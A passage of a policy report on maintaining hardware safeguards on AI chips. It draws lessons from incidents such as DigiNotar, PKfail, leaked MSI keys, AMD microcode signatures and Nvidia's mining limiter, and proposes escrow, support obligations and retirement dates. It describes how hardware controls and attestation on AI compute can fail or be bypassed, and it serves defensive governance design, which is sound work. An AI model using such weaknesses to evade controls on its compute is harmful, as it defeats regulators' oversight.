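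Longer-lived certificates renewed at scheduled inspections seem a better fit. If inspectors visit every 91 days and replace the certificates each time, a site with 200-day certificates can miss one visit and still have 18 days to spare. The drawback is that a refusal to renew may take up to 200 days to have any effect, so the inspectors would also need the authority to shut down machines during a visit.

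## Case reports: leaked keys and withdrawn vendor support

Unlike a lost key, a leaked key stops nothing, so its owner often learns of the leak from somebody else.

### DigiNotar: false certificates and no complete list

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that the main browsers trusted. An intruder got into its outer servers on 17 June 2011 and into its secure network on 1 July, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July but did not immediately tell its customers or the government. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, puts this silence first among the problems. The public found out in late August, about ten weeks after the first break-in, when someone discovered a false certificate for Google in an attack on Gmail users in Iran.

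The intruder had issued at least 531 false certificates, and the attack exposed some 300,000 Iranians, according to SecurityWeek. The intruder had also controlled all eight certificate servers and altered log files, so DigiNotar had no complete list of certificates to revoke. Browser makers therefore removed its root certificates. This blocked the false certificates, including any still undiscovered, but it also invalidated every genuine certificate DigiNotar had issued, some of them for Dutch government websites. The company went bankrupt that September.

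If an intruder got into the authority that certifies AI chips, a regulator might have to either reject every chip certified under that authority or accept forgeries. To avoid this, the manufacturer could give the regulator an independent record by sending it a fingerprint of each device certificate on the day of issue. Verifiers could then reject any certificate not on the list. The web industry adopted public logs of website certificates in the years after DigiNotar for much the same reason.

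### PKfail: test keys in finished products

A computer maker is supposed to create its own platform key, the key at the top of Secure Boot. *PKfail* (2024), a report by the firmware security company Binarly, found that many makers had instead shipped sample keys created by their firmware suppliers. Several makers often shipped the same key. Some of the certificates contained the words "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP".

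Anyone who obtains the private half of such a key can change the lists of software that the computer will run. Secure Boot stays on but gives false assurance, as it has since the computer left the factory. The only lapse in upkeep was that the maker did not replace the key when it took over the supplier's code.

Binarly scanned its own collection of firmware, which CyberInsider describes as covering tens of thousands of devices from makers such as Lenovo, Dell and HP. More than 10% of the images used an untrusted platform key, as did 8% of those from the previous four years. Binarly identified 22 different keys and almost 900 affected devices. The oldest affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

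The company also let people upload firmware for a free check. By September 2024 it had received 10,095 different images, of which 791 (7.8%) had an untrusted key. Binarly (2024) gives 8.5%, which is the number of affected images divided by the number of unaffected ones. The affected products included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. Neither sample shows what share of computers in use has the problem, because a firmware image may run on many machines or on none, and people who suspected a fault were probably more likely to upload theirs.

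The maker can repair an affected computer with a firmware update that replaces the platform key. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, also points owners to a replacement tool from Microsoft and its partners. Someone may already have used the old key to alter the other lists, so Binarly advises checking those as well. However, according to Intel's *PKFail* (2024), every Intel product on Binarly's list had reached the end of its life and would receive no more fixes.

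A chip buyer could easily guard against this mistake by asking the vendor for each root key's certificate and reading the name on it.

### MSI and AMD: whether the vendor could change the check

In spring 2023, criminals published data stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. Binarly found two sets of private keys in the data. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reports that one set signed firmware images for 57 products and the other was for Intel Boot Guard on 116 products. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a computer runs. Tom's Hardware's *Boot Guard Keys From MSI Hack Posted, Endangering PCs* counts 166 systems affected by the Boot Guard keys. Intel said that the computer maker generates these keys and that they are not Intel's own.

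MSI could not revoke the leaked Boot Guard keys on computers it had already sold, because the maker burns a fingerprint of the key into fuses at the factory. Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report* quotes an Intel paper that calls the resulting policy "unalterable for the lifetime of a platform". These computers accept no other key, so MSI would have to sign even security fixes with the leaked key. Binarly (2025) still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025. Caliptra's revocation fuses are meant to avoid this problem.

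Decipher, a security news site, reported at the time that MSI had not addressed the leaked keys. Tom's Hardware advised owners to take updates only from MSI's website. That advice protects owners who want genuine firmware, but it would not stop the owner of an AI chip from deliberately installing forged firmware.

AMD's Zen processors check a signature before accepting new microcode. TechSpot reports that, since the first Zen generation, AMD had based this check on an example key printed in NIST documentation and a function unsuited to the purpose. An administrator of the machine could therefore make the processor accept microcode that AMD had never signed. This undermined SEV, the AMD feature that encrypts virtual machines to protect them from whoever runs the server. AMD said it had received no reports of such an attack, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*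 (2025).

Google's researchers reported the microcode signature flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024 (TechPowerUp's *AMD "Zen 1" to "Zen 4" Processors Affected by Microcode Signature* (2025)). AMD sent computer makers the first server fixes 79 days later, on 13 December, and published its bulletin on 3 February 2025. In April 2025 it added Zen 5, its newest generation, to the list of affected products. The server maker MiTAC dated its own notice 3 June 2025.

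Unlike MSI, AMD could change the check itself, but only through a BIOS update that each owner has to install. *EntrySign* (2026), a guide for Ubuntu Linux users, explains that a machine without the update can't verify microcode in AMD's new signature format. Even an up-to-date operating system then loads nothing newer than the last compatible release, from 27 October 2025. An owner who skips the update therefore also misses later microcode fixes for unrelated flaws. A customer can at least check AMD's attestation report to see whether the server has the fix.

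| Case | What failed | Time before the public knew | Repair | What the repair left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Control of the authority's signing servers | About ten weeks | Browser makers removed the roots | Software that never received the removal |
| PKfail | Replacement of test keys | Up to 12 years | The maker or owner installs a new platform key | Models past the end of support |
| MSI | Custody of the firmware keys | Weeks | None for the fused keys | Every computer with a fused key that leaked |
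| AMD | Choice of key and function | About eight years | BIOS update | Machines whose maker or owner never updates |

### Intel's withdrawal of SGX

A vendor can also end a safeguard deliberately, even when every key is safe. Intel removed SGX from its consumer processors starting with the 11th generation. PowerDVD, the player that had accepted unpatched machines, needed SGX to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, so a new PC could not play discs that an older one could. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reports that Intel's datasheets listed SGX as deprecated. Intel explained the removal in a troubleshooting article for people whose discs already failed to play.

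CyberLink, the maker of PowerDVD, decided that supporting Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on new processors was no longer feasible. Its *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advises owners to keep their 7th- to 10th-generation processors and to check that any new version of Windows or of Intel's drivers still supports SGX before installing it. An owner who follows this advice may postpone security updates to keep watching films. Withdrawing a feature through updates gives people who still need it a reason to stop patching.

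Intel more carefully retired its older attestation service, which checked reports signed with a scheme called EPID. It restricted the service's test environment six months before closing the service on 2 April 2025, and it offered two alternatives. According to Intel's notice, many of the products that used the service were at or near the end of their servicing lifetime. Newer server processors did not support EPID because data-centre customers preferred a method that relied less on Intel's infrastructure (Intel).

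Services that relied on EPID had to change their software, and anyone whose chips supported only EPID had to replace those chips. Secret Network, a privacy blockchain, planned its switch for 21 May 2024. Its announcement shows that the project knew at least ten months ahead that Intel would drop EPID the following year. The switch also let it use newer and faster processors. Oasis, another blockchain, began shutting down its link to the old service months after moving to the new method (*Mainnet IAS Proxy Node (deprecated) is begin decommissioned*).

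Longer notice does not guarantee that everyone will be ready. In late 2022, Intel announced that it would close two old versions of the interface that supplies certificates for SGX, and it later set 31 October 2025 as the latest date for doing so. Scott_R_Intel then told customers in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3* that they had another six months, until 30 April 2026. Intel did not explain the extension, but presumably some customers had not moved after three years of warnings.

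| What ended | Notice | What dependants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| SGX on new consumer processors | A datasheet entry | Keep an older PC and check each update before installing it |
| Intel's EPID attestation service | At least ten months | Change the attestation method, and replace chips that lacked the new one |
| Two old versions of Intel's certificate interface | About three years, plus six months | Rewrite the software that used them |

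Users also depend on the vendor to maintain the services it still offers. Jun Kimura, of the software company Datachain, noticed that a seven-year Intel signing certificate expired on 21 May 2025, because Datachain's verifier strictly checks expiry. He could not renew the certificate himself, so he asked Intel on a public forum whether it would. Intel replied that it had just issued a new one.

When a vendor ends support for a chip, it may stop both looking for flaws and fixing them. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* warns that Intel may not evaluate processors past their servicing lifetime and that its table of vulnerabilities may omit them. A verifier that treated a missing entry as evidence that a processor is safe would give false assurance.

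### The PlayStation clock battery

Sony's PlayStation 4 has a small battery that keeps its clock running. When a player starts a game, the console compares its clock with a remote server to confirm that the player may use the game. If the battery dies, the console asks for the date and tries to confirm it online. If it also can't reach the server, no game will start, even from a disc, according to Video Games Chronicle's *PS4’s latest system update reportedly stops it losing functionality*.

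Either fault alone did little harm, so owners could use the console for years without noticing. But the batteries all run down eventually, and Sony could one day close the server. More than 115 million consoles would then have stopped playing games one by one as their batteries died. The PlayStation 5 had a milder version of the problem, mainly with downloaded games. It would have affected the Digital Edition most, because that model has no disc drive (GamesRadar's *PS5 issue that might have locked players out of digital games*).

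Players publicised the fault in March and April 2021. Sony's firmware update 9.00 fixed it on the PlayStation 4 that September, and another update fixed it on the PlayStation 5 by November. Sony did not mention the first fix in its patch notes, so the evidence comes from owners who tested consoles with dead or missing batteries. Games from the PlayStation Plus subscription still won't start on a PlayStation 5 without a working battery, because the console can't confirm that the subscription is current (Ubergizmo (2021)). The PlayStation 3 still had no fix when Techdirt's *PS4 Battery Time-Keeping Time-Bomb Silently Patched By Sony; PS3 Consoles Still Waiting* appeared.

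Sony could fix the PlayStation 4 easily because it still had the signing key, the engineers and a working update service. A chip vendor that discovered a similar fault after disbanding its team might have none of these. FlexHEG devices would also rely on an onboard clock and a supply of signed messages from outside, so their designers should test what happens when both fail at once. Testing every pair of such dependencies is manageable, since a device with five has only ten pairs.

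Sony let owners of a console that could not check the date play games they had bought, but not games they were renting through a subscription. The subscription games are the closest match to a chip licence, and a regulator would probably want the same stricter rule for chips.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

The nearest precedent for restricting what a GPU may compute is commercial. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to discourage miners from buying cards meant for gamers. The limiter combined changes to the hardware, the BIOS and the driver, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia promised a "secure handshake" between the three and said that owners could not restore full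 speed by going back to an older driver (XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*).

The following month, Nvidia itself released a driver that lifted the limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* explains that version 470.05, a test release for software developers, lacked part of the code that slowed Ethereum mining. Nvidia told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and that the company had removed it (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). By then other websites had copies. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* judged the limiter almost irrelevant after that, though the driver worked only in some configurations.

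The finished cards accepted the test driver without any forgery because it was genuine. A signature shows who released a piece of software, but the handshake could not detect that Nvidia had released the wrong driver. The protection against older drivers did not help either, since this driver was new. PKfail was a related error, in which test keys reached finished products. A vendor can prevent both errors by signing test software with separate keys that the chips it sells will not accept.

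Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia released a driver the next month that removed the limiter. The limiter no longer served a purpose, so removing it was reasonable. The case also shows that a vendor can end a restriction it alone controls with as little as a driver update.

Nvidia had only weak reasons to maintain the limiter. It sold separate cards to miners, which gave it some interest in keeping the two markets apart, but it still made money when a miner bought an unlocked gaming card. No law required the limiter, and Nvidia faced no penalty for the faulty driver beyond embarrassment. A legal duty to maintain such limits would give vendors a stronger reason to do so. A regulator could fine the vendor or require a second signature from an independent tester before chips accept new software. A tester who ran a mining program on version 470.05 would have noticed the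 missing limit in minutes. Requiring this signature would slow security fixes, because the tester would have to approve those too.

In other respects, a legally required safeguard would be harder to maintain. The limiter lost its purpose after 19 months, but an AI chip may need its safeguard for six years or more, and a government trying to evade a treaty has far more to gain than a miner. A fine also wouldn't remove copies of a driver that people already have. The chip would have to reject that driver, for instance because its next licence required a newer one.

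The limiter is only one case, and it concerned a cheap consumer card. It is fair evidence that a large, competent chip maker can undo its own restriction by accident, but weak evidence about how the same company would behave under a legal duty. Nvidia has more commercial reason to maintain its current attestation services than it had to maintain the limiter, because customers who use confidential computing want them to work. That incentive will fade as those customers move to newer chips.

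### Keeping a safeguard alive after the vendor loses interest

A government could require vendors to keep providing patches, reference measurements and responses to revocation checks for a fixed term after the last sale of each chip model. The vendor could set the money aside in advance. If upkeep cost, for illustration, $5 million a year, a six-year term would cost $30 million. For a generation of one million chips, that is $30 a chip, which is very little compared with the price of a data-centre GPU.

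A support obligation binds only a company that still exists. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of its breach becoming public, and no contract could have made it keep answering questions about its certificates. A solvent vendor can comply on paper by keeping a server running while assigning nobody to look for flaws. The obligation would therefore have to include a deadline for fixing flaws.

A vendor can prepare for bankruptcy through key escrow, depositing its signing keys with an independent custodian who releases them if the vendor fails or neglects its duties for, say, 60 days. But every deposit creates another copy that someone could steal, and MSI's fused keys show that a stolen boot key may be impossible to replace. Splitting the deposited key between several custodians reduces the risk, though LMS keys are unsafe to copy even if the copy is split. The deposit would also need to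 include the source code, the build tools and a test chip, because someone has to write a patch before anyone can sign it. The custodian should rehearse a release every year.

That someone could be a successor body, such as a regulator, an industry consortium or an organisation set up by treaty. Secret Network took a step in this direction in late 2025. Until then, the network accepted only software signed by the company that developed it. Secret Network's *Upcoming Network Upgrades* announced that it would drop this requirement, so that outside developers could build new versions and propose them to the network, even if the company closed.

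This is much harder for an AI chip. Vendors treat their firmware as a trade secret, and few engineers outside the company understand it. States would also argue over who controls the successor. On Secret Network, some of the people who vote on changes also run the machines those changes affect. A similar vote among chip owners could gradually loosen the rules.

The remaining option is to accept that support will end and retire the chips on a set date. The same Secret Network announcement set out such a plan for processors that Intel no longer supported. The network would detect the old machines and notify their operators, then block the machines about 30 days later, in early December. Operators had roughly 60 days in all to find replacements. That may be enough for someone who rents a server, but the owner of a large AI data centre would need to know the retirement date at the time of purchase.

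Owners will object that retirement wastes working equipment. A chip that could run for eight years but must stop after six loses a quarter of its useful life. For a regulator, the more serious problem is that refusing a chip's attestations does not switch it off. The owner can keep using it outside the monitored system or sell it to someone who doesn't need attestation, and the regulator then knows less about the chip than before. Retirement therefore works best for chips that need a licence to run or that inspectors can watch the owner destroy.

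A retirement date still seems the best default, because it is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require anyone to keep maintaining an old chip. The vendor's support obligation could run until that date, with escrow in case the vendor fails first. A successor body would be worth its cost mainly for chips that stay dangerous after their retirement date and that nobody can collect.
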